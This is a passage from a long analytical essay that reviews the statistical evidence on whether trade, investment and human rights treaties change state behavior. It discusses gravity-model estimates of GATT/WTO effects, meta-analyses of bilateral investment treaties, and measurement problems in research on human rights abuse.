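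The finding on child labor has a more basic weakness. Reinbold wanted to include child labor but found that the World Bank's figures for these countries were sporadic, especially before the 1990s. Simmons had used those figures in later work on human rights treaties and had to estimate many of the missing years from the years on either side. Reinbold also knew of only one earlier study, by Simmons, that had estimated this convention's effects separately from those of other treaties. This is weak evidence that the convention sent more children to work. A fair reading is that nobody has established harm, and that there is some evidence of a benefit for vaccination.

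### Why effects look larger at signature

The analysis also found larger effects in studies that measured from a treaty's signature than in those that measured from its ratification or entry into force. On a purely legal view, the effects should be smaller from signature, because signature creates only a limited duty and the binding obligations come later.

Hoffman's team attributes the pattern to socialization, the process by which governments absorb the norms of the group they deal with. Officials spend years negotiating with their counterparts, hear the same arguments repeatedly and go home with different ideas about what a respectable government does. On this account, most of a treaty's effect comes from the meetings and the public signing, and the legal mechanisms that follow add little.

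*Before ratification* offers an explanation in which formal ratification matters a great deal. A state that expects to gain from a treaty needs its partners to ratify it too, so that it enters into force. The state can make this more likely by adopting policies early that benefit influential groups in the partner country, who will then support ratification. Suppose a government's emissions are 100 before it signs, fall to 90 while it waits for its partner to ratify, and settle at 88 afterward, while emissions elsewhere stay the same. The treaty's effect is −12 when measured from signature but only −2 when measured from ratification.

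Selection would produce the same pattern even if treaties had no effect. Von Stein found that governments had lifted many of their payment restrictions in the years before they accepted Article VIII. If a government reforms for its own reasons and signs a treaty along the way, the end of the reform will look like a treaty effect in a study that starts near the signature, and a study that starts years later will find little change. The 2022 analysis also compares different studies, which may have looked at different treaties and outcomes. On the Convention against Torture alone, Down To Earth describes one study that found less torture among signatories a year after they signed, and another that found the treaty made torture more likely.

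The explanations predict different things, so researchers could test them against each other. If socialization is responsible, governments that took part in the negotiations should change more than governments that acceded later without taking part, whether or not the treaty takes effect. If governments are trying to secure entry into force, the early changes should be concentrated where a partner's ratification is in doubt and a concession could secure it. If the cause is selection, the changes should have begun before the negotiations did.

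## Does membership of the GATT or WTO increase trade?

Trade agreements were among the few treaties with a measurable benefit in the pooled results, but the best-known study of the largest one, the GATT and its successor the WTO, found almost no evidence that it had increased trade. Later estimates range from no effect to more than a doubling of trade, mostly because economists analyzed the trade figures differently.

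Twenty-three countries signed the GATT in October 1947. They agreed to cut tariffs and promised each other most-favored-nation treatment, which means a member offering one country a lower tariff must offer it to every member. Eight rounds of negotiations extended the cuts before the WTO replaced the GATT in 1995. The WTO added rules on services and intellectual property and a permanent system for settling disputes. According to the WTO, world trade in 2000 was 22 times its 1950 level. Some of that growth would have happened without any agreement, because economies grew and transport became cheaper.

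### The gravity model

To estimate how much two countries would have traded anyway, economists use the gravity model. It predicts trade from the size of the two economies and the distance between them, much as Newton's law predicts the pull between two bodies from their masses and distance. In simplified form, the equation that Rose (2003), in *Do We Really Know that the WTO Increases Trade?*, used is:

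log(trade) = *a* × log(GDP₁ × GDP₂) − *b* × log(distance) + other influences + γ₁ × both + γ₂ × one + error

Each row of data describes a pair of countries in one year. "Both" equals 1 if both countries are members that year, and "one" equals 1 if exactly one is. Each indicator equals 0 for two outsiders. The coefficient γ₁ therefore compares trade between two members with trade between two outsiders that are similar in size, distance and the other influences, which include a shared language, a shared border and colonial history. The coefficient γ₂ makes the same comparison for a member and an outsider. It would be negative if members bought from each other instead of from outsiders.

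Because the equation uses the logarithm of trade, its coefficients need converting into percentages. A γ₁ of 0.21 means membership multiplies trade by exp(0.21), or about 1.23, which is an increase of 23 percent. For small coefficients the percentage is close to 100 times the coefficient, but for large ones it is much higher. A coefficient of 0.69 means trade doubles, and a coefficient of 1 means it rises by 172 percent.

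The model predicts trade well. In Rose's main estimates, doubling the distance between two countries cut their trade by a little more than half, and the model as a whole accounted for nearly two-thirds of the variation in trade.

### Rose's null result

Andrew Rose, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, applied this equation to almost 235,000 records covering about 175 countries over 50 years. Two members traded about three and a half times as much as two outsiders when the equation left out distance and economic size, but the difference disappeared when it included them. The estimates were then −0.04 for γ₁, or about 4 percent less trade, and −0.06 for γ₂, and neither was statistically significant. In the executive summary of the 2003 draft, Rose answers the question in its title with "No." A shorter version appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 2004.

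The test had enough statistical power to detect a large benefit. The 95 percent interval for γ₁ runs from about −13 to +6 percent, which excludes a large benefit if the equation is right. The same equation also showed large effects for other policies. For example, trade was more than twice as high where a rich country gave a developing country lower tariffs under the Generalized System of Preferences.

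Rose varied the countries, the years and the statistical method. Across 80 estimates, γ₁ averaged 0.05 and was negative in 39. A few results suggested that membership increased trade. Data from 1950 alone gave a coefficient of 0.59, and adding a fixed effect for each country to the main equation gave 0.15, which is three times its standard error and implies a 16 percent increase in trade. Rose called the result an "interesting mystery" and did not conclude that the GATT and WTO had failed to increase trade.

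One possible explanation is that joining did not make governments change their policies. Rose tested this in a companion paper, *Do WTO Members Have a More Liberal Trade Policy?*, and found that almost none of 64 measures of trade policy, such as tariffs and other barriers, was significantly related to membership. Countries that did open up to trade usually did so many years after joining. According to *Does the World Trade Organization Actually Promote World Trade?*, the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of both papers, a typical country's imports and exports together equaled 73.1 percent of its GDP five years before joining and 70.4 percent five years after. Average tariffs rose slightly, from 12.5 to 13.1 percent. Mexico's tariffs averaged 6.4 percent of the value of its imports when it joined in 1986 and 7.1 percent five years later.

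Mexico was not necessarily breaking any rules. The volume of trade depends on policy and much else, so it does not measure compliance. Even a country's tariffs are not enough to judge whether it is complying without knowing what it promised, and many members had promised very little.

### Rich members and poor members

The GATT required much more of rich countries than of poor ones. *The WTO Promotes Trade, Strongly But Unevenly* (Subramanian and Wei, 2003) reports that industrial countries cut their average tariffs from over 15 percent in 1947 to about 4.5 percent. Under "special and differential treatment," developing countries had accepted ceilings on less than a third of their tariffs even by the late 1980s, and those ceilings were typically 10 to 15 percentage points above the tariffs they charged. For example, a country that charged 20 percent under a ceiling of 32 percent could raise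 its tariff by half and still comply. For these members the GATT was a shallow treaty in Downs's sense, so there was little reason to expect it to increase their trade.

Subramanian and Wei therefore estimated separate effects for industrial and developing members. Rose had averaged trade in both directions, but they looked only at imports, because a country that cuts its tariffs should expect to import more. They also gave every importer and every exporter its own fixed effect. Trade theory calls for something like this because trade between two countries also depends on how easily each can trade with others. Australia and New Zealand trade more with each other than two similar countries equally far apart in Europe would, because they are so far from other countries.

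With all members treated as one group, these changes lowered the estimated effect of membership, and members imported 11 percent less than other countries. When industrial and developing members were separated, industrial members imported about 65 percent more. The estimate for developing members was small, positive in some versions and negative in others. Developing members that joined after 1990, when the terms of entry had become stricter, imported about 30 percent more by 2000.

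The best evidence that this reflects the agreement, rather than some other feature of rich countries, comes from comparing types of goods. Industrial members imported far more of the manufactured goods on which the United States and the European Union charged no tariff. They did not import significantly more clothing or footwear, on which they had kept high tariffs, and they imported about 60 percent less farm produce. If rich countries were more inclined to import in general, the difference should not have followed tariffs so closely.

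The 65 percent figure still compares members with non-members, and for most of the period nearly every industrial country was a member. When Subramanian and Wei followed the same pairs of countries over time, the estimated gain fell to about 38 percent. This estimate is closer to the effect of the treaty because it measures how trade changed when a country joined.

### Members in all but name

Tomz, Goldstein and Rivers (2007), in *Do We Really Know That the WTO Increases Trade?*, a comment that shares its title with Rose's article, objected that Rose had put many countries in the wrong group. *Institutions in International Relations* (Goldstein, Rivers and Tomz 2007), a longer article by the same three political scientists, sets out the history. Founding members could extend the GATT to their colonies, and most did. When a colony became independent, members generally kept applying the agreement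 to it, often for years, while the new state decided whether to join. Other countries took part provisionally. Japan's trade with participating members, for example, followed GATT rules from 1953, two years before it formally joined. None of these participants could vote, but they gave and received the same low tariffs as members.

Counting participants as outsiders understates the treaty's effect on trade. Suppose taking part raises trade between two countries from 100 to 145, but half of the pairs in the comparison group are also taking part. The comparison group's average is then 122.5, so the estimated gain is 18 percent instead of the true 45 percent.

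Rose's coding also had mistakes in the other direction. A clause in the GATT let a country refuse to apply the agreement to a new member, and 14 members used it against Japan in 1955. Rose counted those pairs as trading under the agreement when they were not. *On the Effects of GATT/WTO Membership on Trade* (Larch, Monteiro and colleagues, 2019) reports a gain of 45 percent with the corrected classification.

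The corrected result did not hold under a different model. Roy (2011), in *Is the WTO Mystery Really Solved?*, noted that earlier studies had either dropped pairs of countries that did not trade at all or failed to control properly for countries' other trading options. The usual equation excludes those pairs because zero has no logarithm, so it cannot detect an agreement's effect on countries that begin trading because of it. Roy kept them by adding 1 to every trade figure before taking the logarithm, and gave each country a separate fixed effect for each year to allow for changes in its trading options. With both changes, Roy found no gain in trade over the whole period from either formal membership or the broader definition. When Roy analyzed each decade separately, only the broader definition showed a gain, and only for 1950–1960.

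Roy was right that the earlier result was fragile, but these estimates are poor evidence that the agreement had no effect. Under the broader definition, the coefficient for two participants was −11.7, which would mean that taking part reduces trade by more than 99.99 percent. For formal members it was −1.6 with a standard error of 2.8, so the 95 percent interval runs from almost no trade to about fifty times as much as without membership.

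The likely cause is that the fixed effects and the membership indicators measure almost the same thing. For any pair of countries, "one" plus twice "both" equals the number of members in the pair. The fixed effects for each country in each year already capture that number, which leaves almost no variation for estimating the two coefficients separately.

### Adding what countries sell at home

Those fixed effects cause a further problem, because most WTO members charge their most-favored-nation tariffs to everyone, including outsiders. A country that opens up in this way will import more from all sides, and the fixed effect for that country and year will absorb the whole increase. Suppose its buyers spend 100 in total, and the country joins and lowers its tariffs for everyone:

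| Spending on | Before joining | After joining |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic goods | 80 | 76 |
| Imports from members | 10 | 12 |
| Imports from non-members | 10 | 12 |

After the country joined, its imports rose from 25 percent of its spending on domestic goods to 32 percent. A researcher with data only on international trade would see that imports from members and non-members were equal both before and after, and would conclude that joining had no effect.

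Larch and colleagues added domestic sales, calculated as each country's output minus its exports, to manufacturing data for 178 countries and territories from 1980 to 2016. They estimated the effects with Poisson pseudo-maximum likelihood, which uses trade itself rather than its logarithm and so can include pairs of countries with no trade. Without domestic sales, the coefficient for two members was −0.21, or 19 percent less trade. With domestic sales, membership raised trade between a member and an outsider by 88 percent and trade between two members by 171 percent. The published version, *On the trade effects of GATT/WTO membership* (Larch, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025), covers 186 countries and lowers these figures to 72 and 140 percent.

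This may explain why other economists using the same estimation method had agreed with Rose. *Does the GATT/WTO promote trade? After all, Rose was right* (Esteve-Pérez, Gil-Pareja and Llorca-Vivero, 2019) found that regional trade agreements and currency unions increased trade but that joining the GATT or WTO did not.

Including domestic sales is reasonable because theories of trade treat selling at home as an alternative to selling abroad. But the size of the estimated effect also depends on other choices. When Larch and colleagues used ordinary regression on the logarithm of trade, their estimates were much smaller and not statistically significant. Two of the four authors worked at the WTO, though anyone can check the calculation with similar data.

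Selection is a more serious concern. Rose observed that governments may join because they want more trade, which would push the estimate upward. This bias matters far more for an estimate of 171 percent than for an estimate of zero. Adding domestic sales makes the problem worse. In Roy's model, the fixed effects removed the effect of any general opening of a country's economy, whatever its cause. In the newer model, a general opening that coincides with joining counts as an effect of membership, including the part that a reforming government would have carried out anyway. Larch and colleagues controlled for income, population and the quality of political institutions, and the result barely changed. But none of these controls measures a government's determination to open its economy, which was also the missing variable in the dispute over Article VIII.

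Anticipation could bias the estimate the other way. Subramanian and Wei describe how China's obligations grew during 13 years of negotiations before it joined in 2001, so a study that dates membership from 2001 will miss any reforms China made before then to gain entry.

### Pooling 2,547 estimates

By 2022, more than 2,000 publications had cited Rose's article. Campos, Larch and colleagues (2025), in *Does the WTO Promote Trade?*, searched them for estimates of the effect of membership on trade and found 2,547 estimates in 71 papers. The average coefficient was 0.21 when both countries were members, equivalent to 23 percent more trade, and 0.13 when only one was, equivalent to 14 percent more. Individual coefficients ranged from −5.67 to +8.01 and often varied widely within a single paper.

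The team then used regression to test which features of a study went with higher or lower estimates for trade between two members. Estimates that left out domestic trade had coefficients about 0.35 lower, and those that used a method other than Poisson pseudo-maximum likelihood had coefficients 0.24 higher. For a study with all the features the team considers best practice, the regression predicts that trade rises by about 50 percent. That figure depends on the team's view of best practice, and two of the team, Mario Larch and Yoto Yotov, had helped write the paper that introduced domestic trade into this debate.

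The team also made its own estimates, using trade from 1948 to 2019, and put the gain between 38 and 54 percent, depending on how globalization is treated. The lower estimate controls for the general rise in international trade relative to domestic trade each year, which removes the effect of better communications but also some of the effect of the WTO's own tariff cuts. The higher estimate omits that control, so it may include the effect of better communications as well as that of the WTO. In seven databases, the lower version gave gains from 19 to 40 percent and the higher version from 28 to 73 percent. When the team dropped domestic trade from the higher version, none of the seven showed a significant gain, which reproduced Rose's null result.

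These gains are smaller than the 171 percent found by Larch and colleagues, partly because the comparison is different. The range of 38 to 54 percent compares pairs of members with all other pairs, including those with one member, which may also have gained through spillovers. When Campos and colleagues separated out the pairs with one member, the gain for two members in their main database rose to between 73 and 103 percent.

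Campos and colleagues report no evidence of publication bias. If journals favored large positive results, imprecise studies should report larger effects than precise ones, because they need a larger effect to reach statistical significance. For pairs of countries that were both members, less precise studies reported slightly smaller effects, though this relationship was not significant at the usual threshold. Campos and colleagues suggest that the debate prevented publication bias because it began with a null result and journals were then willing to publish both sides.

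A further test in the paper's appendix, however, estimates that significant negative results were only about a third as likely to appear as significant positive ones. Correcting for this cuts the average gain to about 5 percent. The test assumes that true effects follow a bell curve, so a real scarcity of negative effects could look like missing studies. Even with that caveat, "no evidence of publication bias" is too strong a summary.

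Studies also disagree about who gained. Campos and colleagues find that the effect on farm and manufacturing trade was two to three times the effect on services. They find large gains in trade involving developing countries and little or none in trade between rich ones, perhaps because the European Union and similar arrangements had already opened those markets. Subramanian and Wei had found nearly the opposite, with gains for rich importers, little for most developing ones and a large shortfall in farm imports. The studies cover different years and define their comparisons differently, but their conflicting results still make it harder to explain how membership increases trade.

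Membership probably increases trade, but the size of the effect is unclear. Rose's estimate was near zero because of decisions about which countries to count as members, which members to average together and whether to include domestic sales. Standard errors don't account for these decisions, so even a precise estimate of zero can be wrong. Null results for other treaties usually rest on less data and have had fewer critics. But large positive estimates need the same scrutiny, since the 171 percent figure depends as much on modeling choices as Rose's minus 4 percent did.

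## Do investment treaties attract foreign investment?

A bilateral investment treaty commits two governments to protect investors who come from the other country. Governments have negotiated more than 3,000 of these treaties (Brada, Drabek and Iwasaki 2020, *Does Investor Protection Increase Foreign Direct Investment?*). Most host governments sign them hoping to attract foreign direct investment, in which foreign companies build or buy businesses in the country.

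Investment treaties address a problem that begins once a company has spent its money. A company planning a power station can demand low taxes before it builds, because it can still go elsewhere. After it builds, it cannot move the station, and the government can raise the taxes or seize the plant. Economists call this the obsolescing bargain. A company that foresees it may not build, even if the government intends to keep its word.

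In a typical investment treaty, each government promises to treat the other's investors fairly and no worse than domestic companies or investors from third countries. It also accepts rules on when it may expropriate their property. Under most of these treaties, a company that thinks a government has broken its promises can file a claim for arbitration, usually at a center run by the World Bank Group. It doesn't need to win in the host country's courts or persuade its own government to act. The arbitrators decide whether the claim is justified and, if so, how much the government must pay.

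### Binding a government and attracting money

A treaty can bind a government without bringing in any investment. There is good evidence that investment treaties have legal force. Kim and Steinbach report in *Rising Protectionism and Foreign Direct Investment* that investors had brought more than 1,000 arbitration cases by 2019 and had won about 70 percent of the publicly available decisions. By 2022, governments had terminated more than 390 investment agreements, and for five years in a row they had ended more than they signed. These terminations suggest that the treaties burdened governments, which would otherwise have had little reason to leave them.

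None of this measures how much the treaties changed governments' treatment of investors. Arbitration cases record when a government allegedly broke its promises, but nobody has a list of the seizures that governments considered and dropped. A thousand cases could be the rare failures of a strong deterrent, or they could mean that governments often broke the rules and sometimes had to pay compensation.

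Host governments wanted investment treaties to bring in more foreign investment, so most statistical research has tested whether investment rises. This is a demanding test because the outcome depends on companies that never signed the treaty. A government could treat foreign investors much better and still attract no more investment if its market is small or its roads are bad.

### Why the early studies disagreed

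Two early studies reached opposite conclusions. Mary Hallward-Driemeier's *Do bilateral investment treaties attract foreign direct investment?* (2003) found no significant effect on investment from rich countries to developing ones. Eric Neumayer and Laura Spess's *Do bilateral investment treaties increase foreign direct investment to developing countries?* (2005) found that developing countries with more treaties received more investment.

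The studies may disagree partly because they compared different things. Hallward-Driemeier compared investment between pairs of countries, while Neumayer and Spess related a country's total inflows to the treaties it had signed. This matters because, as Bellak's *Economic Impact of Investment Agreements* (2015) explains, a treaty might attract investment in two ways. It protects companies based in the partner country, and it may also signal to companies everywhere that the government is trustworthy. A comparison of pairs misses the effect of the signal, because companies from countries without a treaty respond to it too. A study of total inflows can detect that effect, but if the government signed treaties while it was opening its economy, the estimate may also include the effects of its other reforms.

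The two studies also disagreed about which countries benefit. *The impact of heterogeneity in bilateral investment treaties on foreign direct investment* (Zhu, Kim and Hwang, 2025) summarizes the dispute. Hallward-Driemeier's results suggested that treaties complement good courts and secure property rights but do not replace them. Neumayer and Spess objected that treaties would then work best in the countries that need them least, and argued that a treaty can make up for weak domestic institutions. Later studies have supported both views.

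### Correcting for publication bias

Bellak pooled 309 estimates from 40 studies. Each estimate is the percentage change in investment associated with one more treaty, so the results are easy to interpret. But Bellak had to leave out studies that did not report enough information to calculate this figure, and two more whose authors did not want their work included.

The correction for publication bias relies on a pattern that Campos and colleagues also looked for in trade studies: if journals prefer significant positive results, imprecise studies will tend to report larger effects than precise ones. Bellak's method fits a line through the results:

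reported effect = *a* + *b* × standard error

If *b* is clearly above zero, publication bias is likely. The intercept *a* is the effect expected from a perfectly precise study. For example, if studies with a standard error of 6 report an average gain of 13 percent, and those with a standard error of 2 report 5 percent, the line reaches 1 percent at a standard error of zero. If *a* is statistically distinguishable from zero, the literature passes the test for a genuine effect. Researchers then usually estimate the size of that effect with a similar equation that uses the squared standard error.

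Bellak's main results for investment entering a country were:

| Outcome | Number of estimates | Average effect | After correction | Passes the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly investment between two countries | 79 | 13.8% | 8.2% | No |
| Accumulated investment between two countries | 11 | 8.7% | 3.2% | No |
| A country's total yearly inflow, per extra treaty | 111 | 9.1% | 2.3% | Yes |

Brada and colleagues cite 2.3 percent as Bellak's corrected effect on investment flows, but that figure applies only to the last row of the table. For pairs of countries, the corrected effect was 8.2 percent, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Pooling all 309 estimates gave an effect of about 2 percent, which was statistically distinguishable from zero.

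Bellak called the 2.3 percent effect economically negligible because investment flows vary so much from year to year, but that is debatable. If a treaty partner supplies 5 percent of a country's foreign investment, its companies would have to invest 46 percent more to raise the total by 2.3 percent. Either the treaty has a large effect on the partner's companies, or it attracts investors from elsewhere, or the estimate includes the effects of other reforms. Other reforms may account for much of the 2.3 percent. The most precise tenth of these estimates averaged only about 1.5 percent.

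Selection also seems to have inflated many of the original results. Governments may sign treaties with countries whose companies already invest heavily or are about to. Among the studies of yearly investment between pairs of countries, those that ignored this possibility found an average effect of 24 percent, while those that tried to allow for it found an average of 4 percent.

### From a small positive effect to zero

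Brada and colleagues wanted to include studies that Bellak could not use, so they converted every result to a partial correlation. This measures how closely investment and treaties move together when the other variables in the equation are held constant. It runs from −1 to 1, and the formula is:

*r* = *t* / √(*t*² + *df*)

Here *t* is the estimate divided by its standard error, and *df* (degrees of freedom) is roughly the number of observations minus the number of estimated coefficients. A *t* of 2 gives a partial correlation of about 0.10 with 400 degrees of freedom but only 0.02 with 10,000.

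In an earlier draft, Brada and colleagues pooled 1,099 estimates from 41 studies. The average partial correlation was 0.023, or between 0.015 and 0.017 after correction for publication bias, and they concluded that investment agreements have a small but genuine positive effect on foreign investment. The published version covers 2,107 estimates from 74 studies and calls the effect "so small as to be considered zero."

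The average estimate rose from 0.023 in the draft to 0.032 in the later version, and the average among estimates with adequate statistical power rose from 0.014 to 0.017, so the evidence had not become weaker. Both versions compared the results with a benchmark of 0.07, below which an effect counts as very small by the standards of economics as a whole. A footnote in the draft had noted that the same results would look moderate by the standards of some branches of economics.

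Treaties can bring in substantial investment even when the partial correlation is near zero. Suppose that, after allowing for the control variables, the logarithm of investment has a standard deviation of 2 and the treaty indicator has a standard deviation of 0.3. A partial correlation of 0.03 then implies a coefficient of 0.03 × 2 / 0.3 = 0.2, or about 22 percent more investment. Investment varies so much for other reasons that a treaty can explain almost none of the variation and still be worth having. Brada and colleagues accept that the true effect may be positive and that current methods may be too weak to detect it. The median estimate in their sample had a statistical power of only 16 percent.

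The draft also tested each type of agreement separately, and only multilateral investment treaties, which cover several countries at once, failed the test for a genuine effect. (One sentence in the introduction refers to multilateral trade agreements instead, but the results, abstract and conclusion all refer to investment treaties.) The finding was weak because it came from 114 estimates in only two studies. The published version has 180 estimates from nine studies, none of them with adequate statistical power, and describes the effects of all types of agreement as negligible.

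The investors' home country affected the results most. In the draft, studies of American investors reported partial correlations about 0.08 higher than studies of investors from a mix of countries, a difference larger than the overall average. The draft suggests that this is partly because American treaties protect investors more strongly and make it easier for them to enter a market. Other research is less consistent. According to Zhu and colleagues, one study of developing countries found that only treaties with the United States raised investment, while another found that treaties increased total foreign investment in South America but not investment from the United States.

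### Arbitration clauses and treaty quality

If strong protection explains the American results, treaties with stronger terms should attract more investment. Most studies could not test this because they counted all treaties equally.

Research on arbitration clauses has produced conflicting results, sometimes from the same team. Kim and Steinbach describe a 2011 study by Axel Berger and colleagues, which found that arbitration clauses accounted for most of the effect of investment treaties in Central Europe. The following year, the team added more countries and allowed for regional trade agreements, and found that the clauses played only a minor role. Later studies by other researchers, including one on Latin America, linked stronger clauses to more investment. Treaties with strong clauses may also differ from other treaties in many ways, so even a consistent pattern would not prove that the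 clauses were responsible.

Zhu and colleagues scored treaties' quality for investors on 101 features, such as which investments they cover and how investors can settle disputes. Labor and environmental standards lower a treaty's score. In data on 203 home countries and 196 host countries from 2009 to 2021, each additional investor-friendly provision was associated with 0.3 percent more accumulated investment, and a treaty of average quality was associated with 20.6 percent more. The association was stronger in host countries with good institutions, as Hallward-Driemeier had suggested.

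The 20.6 percent figure implies that a pair of countries with no treaty scores zero. If so, most of the variation in scores comes from whether a pair has a treaty, and the result may reveal little about which provisions matter. The study also gave each pair its own fixed effect, so the estimate depends only on treaties that began, ended or changed between 2009 and 2021.

Kim and Steinbach used records of individual investment transactions from 2003 to 2018 and found that agreements in force before 2010 raised investment by 10.4 percent, while later ones had no significant effect. They attribute the difference to weaker terms in the later agreements, because governments had begun to limit investors' rights. Agreements that scored high on an index of investor protection raised investment by 9.7 percent, while those that scored low had no detectable effect. The later agreements also had fewer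 years in which to show a benefit, so weaker terms may not fully explain the difference. The studies that disagree about recent treaties also measured investment differently, so it is hard to say which is right.

### What happened when treaties ended

If a treaty attracts investment, ending it should reduce investment. Public Citizen, an advocacy group critical of investor arbitration, tested this in *Termination of Bilateral Investment Treaties Has Not Negatively Affected Countries' Foreign Direct Investment Inflows*, which covers 32 terminations by Ecuador, Bolivia, South Africa, Indonesia and India. It compared investment from the former treaty partner over up to five years before and after each termination. Investment rose in 18 cases and fell in 14. After Bolivia ended its treaty with Spain, for example, average yearly investment from Spain rose from $163 million to $457 million.

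These figures show that ending a treaty does not always drive investors away, but the brief has no comparison group, so they don't show that it does no harm. If investment would have risen in 24 of the 32 cases had the treaties continued, a rise in only 18 would mean that ending them did harm. Many treaties also go on protecting existing investments for ten years or more after they end, so the full effect may not appear within a few years.

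Kim and Steinbach did use a comparison group and found that ending an agreement reduced investment by 10.6 percent. That drop is close in size to the gain they found from the older agreements, which makes both estimates more believable.

Even a comparison group can mislead if investors reroute their money. Brada and colleagues' draft describes treaty shopping, in which a company whose own country has a weak treaty with the host country sets up an affiliate in a third country with a stronger treaty and invests through it. Official statistics may record the money as coming from the affiliate's country.

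Companies could do the same after a termination. India, for example, gave notice in 2016 that it would end 58 treaties, according to Public Citizen. As a simplified illustration, suppose two countries each invest 100 units in India, India ends its treaty with one of them, and some of that country's companies reroute their money through the other:

| Source of investment | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
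| Country that lost its treaty | 100 | 80 |
| Country that kept its treaty | 100 | 120 |
| India's total | 200 | 200 |

Twenty units have moved from one route to the other. Investment from the country that lost its treaty is now 33 percent lower than investment from the country that kept it, and a difference-in-differences analysis would treat that gap as an effect of the termination, even though India has lost no investment. With two groups of equal size, moving fewer than six of every 100 units would produce a gap of 10.6 percent, the size of the fall that Kim and Steinbach found.

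Kim and Steinbach's estimate may therefore overstate what host countries lost if the study's transaction records list the country the money passed through instead of the country it came from. Rerouting would still suggest that investors value treaty protection, because setting up an affiliate abroad takes some effort.

Rerouting can also make a new treaty look more successful than it is. If two countries each invested 100 units in India, and India signed a treaty with one of them, investors in the other might reroute 20 units through the treaty partner. Investment from the partner would then be 120 units, 50 percent more than the 80 units from the other country. A study of country pairs would show a large gain from the treaty, although India had received no additional money.

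## Do human rights treaties reduce abuse?

Foreign companies can often demand money from a government that breaks an investment treaty. People whose own government tortures them rarely have such a strong remedy, and other governments have little reason to act because the abuse doesn't harm them. Many treaties rely on reciprocity, meaning that each government complies if the others do and responds to violations in kind. But no government would torture its own citizens to punish another government for torture, so if human rights treaties reduce abuse, they must do it some other way.

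Most of the statistical research concerns six United Nations treaties adopted between 1965 and 1989. They cover racial discrimination, civil and political rights, economic and social rights, discrimination against women, torture, and children's rights. In 2001 their membership ranged from 124 for the torture convention to 191 for the children's convention.

### Worse records after ratification

The early studies found no benefit. In 1999 the political scientist Linda Camp Keith compared 178 countries from 1976 to 1993 and found that ratifying the covenant on civil and political rights did not improve any of four measures of rights. *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), by the legal scholar Oona Hathaway, tested a wider set of treaties using data on 166 countries over nearly 40 years. It covered genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's share of seats in parliament,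 and controlled for democracy, war, income and each country's record the year before.

No treaty was reliably associated with better practices, and several were associated with worse ones. Some of the links to worse practices held whether or not the equation gave each country its own baseline. A regional torture convention in the Americas was associated with more recorded torture, and the European Convention on Human Rights with more unfair trials. Other results depended on the baselines. Members of the Genocide Convention had worse records than expected only when the equation included those baselines, and members of the United Nations torture convention only when it left them out. In a later essay, Hathaway writes that the average torture records of members and non-members are nearly impossible to tell apart.

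The political scientist Emilie Hafner-Burton and the sociologist Kiyoteru Tsutsui reached a bleaker conclusion in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005). They used data from 1976 to 1999 and scored repression on a five-point scale, from systematic terror to rare abuse. The more of the six treaties a country had ratified, the worse it scored. The coefficient was −0.069 per treaty, with a standard error of 0.02, though it isn't measured in points on the five-point scale. In a version that allowed for civil war, the increase in repression associated with ratifying all six treaties was a little over 40 percent of the increase associated with a civil war.

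Ratification alone is unlikely to have done so much damage. When Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui added year fixed effects, the coefficient fell to −0.034 and was no longer statistically significant. That version also left out each country's previous score, so the year effects may not explain the whole drop. Still, the drop suggests that part of the apparent harm came from comparing later years, when more countries had ratified and recorded abuse was worse, with earlier ones.

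Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui also found that countries whose citizens belonged to more international nongovernmental organizations had better human rights records. Links to a little over 200 more organizations were associated with an improvement about as large as the harm associated with one more treaty. They argue that treaties help indirectly, because activists can hold governments to promises they never meant to keep. But governments that tolerate such organizations may also be less inclined to repress people, and controlling for democracy accounts for only part of that difference.

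### Ratifying for credit

Hathaway explains the poor results much as Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui do. Because nobody enforces the treaties, a government can ratify them to declare its good intentions without having to change its behavior. Other countries may then ease their pressure for real reform. Iraq had ratified five of the six treaties by 1994, when Amnesty International described repression there as extreme and systematic.

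There is good evidence that repressive governments often join human rights treaties. Hathaway (2007), in *Why Do Countries Commit to Human Rights Treaties?*, predicted that a bad human rights record would deter democracies from joining but not autocracies, because only democracies have courts and voters that might enforce the treaty. The ratification records of more than 160 countries broadly fit this. They support the claim that autocracies lose little by ratifying, and suggest that some democratic governments expect a treaty to constrain them.

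The evidence that governments earn credit for ratifying is much weaker. In 2015 Richard Nielsen and Beth Simmons looked for increases in aid, economic agreements and public praise after countries ratified four human rights treaties, and found almost none. Governments may still ratify because they hope for rewards or don't want to be among the few that stay out. But if other countries barely respond to ratification, ratifying is unlikely to give a government much cover for further abuse.

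Selection is a simpler explanation for the apparent harm. The Monkey Cage's *Do Human Rights Treaties Work* (2013) describes how the political scientist Yonatan Lupu tested this explanation with a method for analyzing the United States Congress. The method places legislators on a scale based on their past votes, which helps predict their votes on new bills. Lupu treated ratifications much like votes to estimate how inclined each state was to commit to a treaty. He concluded that selection probably accounts for the link between ratification and abuse.

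Lupu's method has an advantage over ordinary matching because a state's record of joining treaties may reflect attitudes that its income and form of government do not. But the method cannot distinguish a government that ratifies every treaty out of conviction from one that does so for show.

Results also differ by treaty, as Reinbold noted in a review of earlier research. In a 2010 study, for example, Daniel Hill found better practices under the convention on discrimination against women and worse ones under the torture convention.

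### Stricter monitors and constant scores

Most of these studies measure abuse with scores that researchers derive from the annual reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department. By those scores, governments treated people about as badly in 2010 as in the late 1970s. *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time* (Fariss 2014) argues that abuse declined but the monitors became stricter, because they looked harder for abuse, gained access to more places and counted more acts as abuse.

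Suppose a government tortured 100 prisoners in 1985 and monitors learned of 50 cases. In 2005 it tortured 60, and monitors learned of 54. Recorded torture rose by 8 percent even though actual torture fell by 40 percent. If the government ratified the torture convention between those years, the treaty would appear to have increased torture.

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui cite Guatemala, which had ratified all six treaties by 1992 and had an extremely bad human rights record two years later. But Fariss points out that the State Department's reports on Guatemala became much longer and more specific between 1981 and 2001. Researchers rated torture there as more frequent in 2001 than in 1991, but the change may partly reflect better information. Courts also became stricter. In a 1999 case against France, the European Court of Human Rights said it might in future classify as torture some acts it had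 previously treated as a lesser form of abuse.

To correct for this, Fariss combined 13 sources of data in a statistical model. Eight come from monitors' reports. The other five record events such as genocides and mass killings, and researchers update them when new evidence emerges. The model assumes that the standard behind these event records stays constant, while the standard behind the reports can change from year to year. The resulting scores cover 1949 to 2010 and show that respect for human rights has improved. With these scores, countries that ratified the torture convention have better records than countries that did not. Fariss later reported similar results for other human rights treaties in *The Changing Standard of Accountability* (2017).

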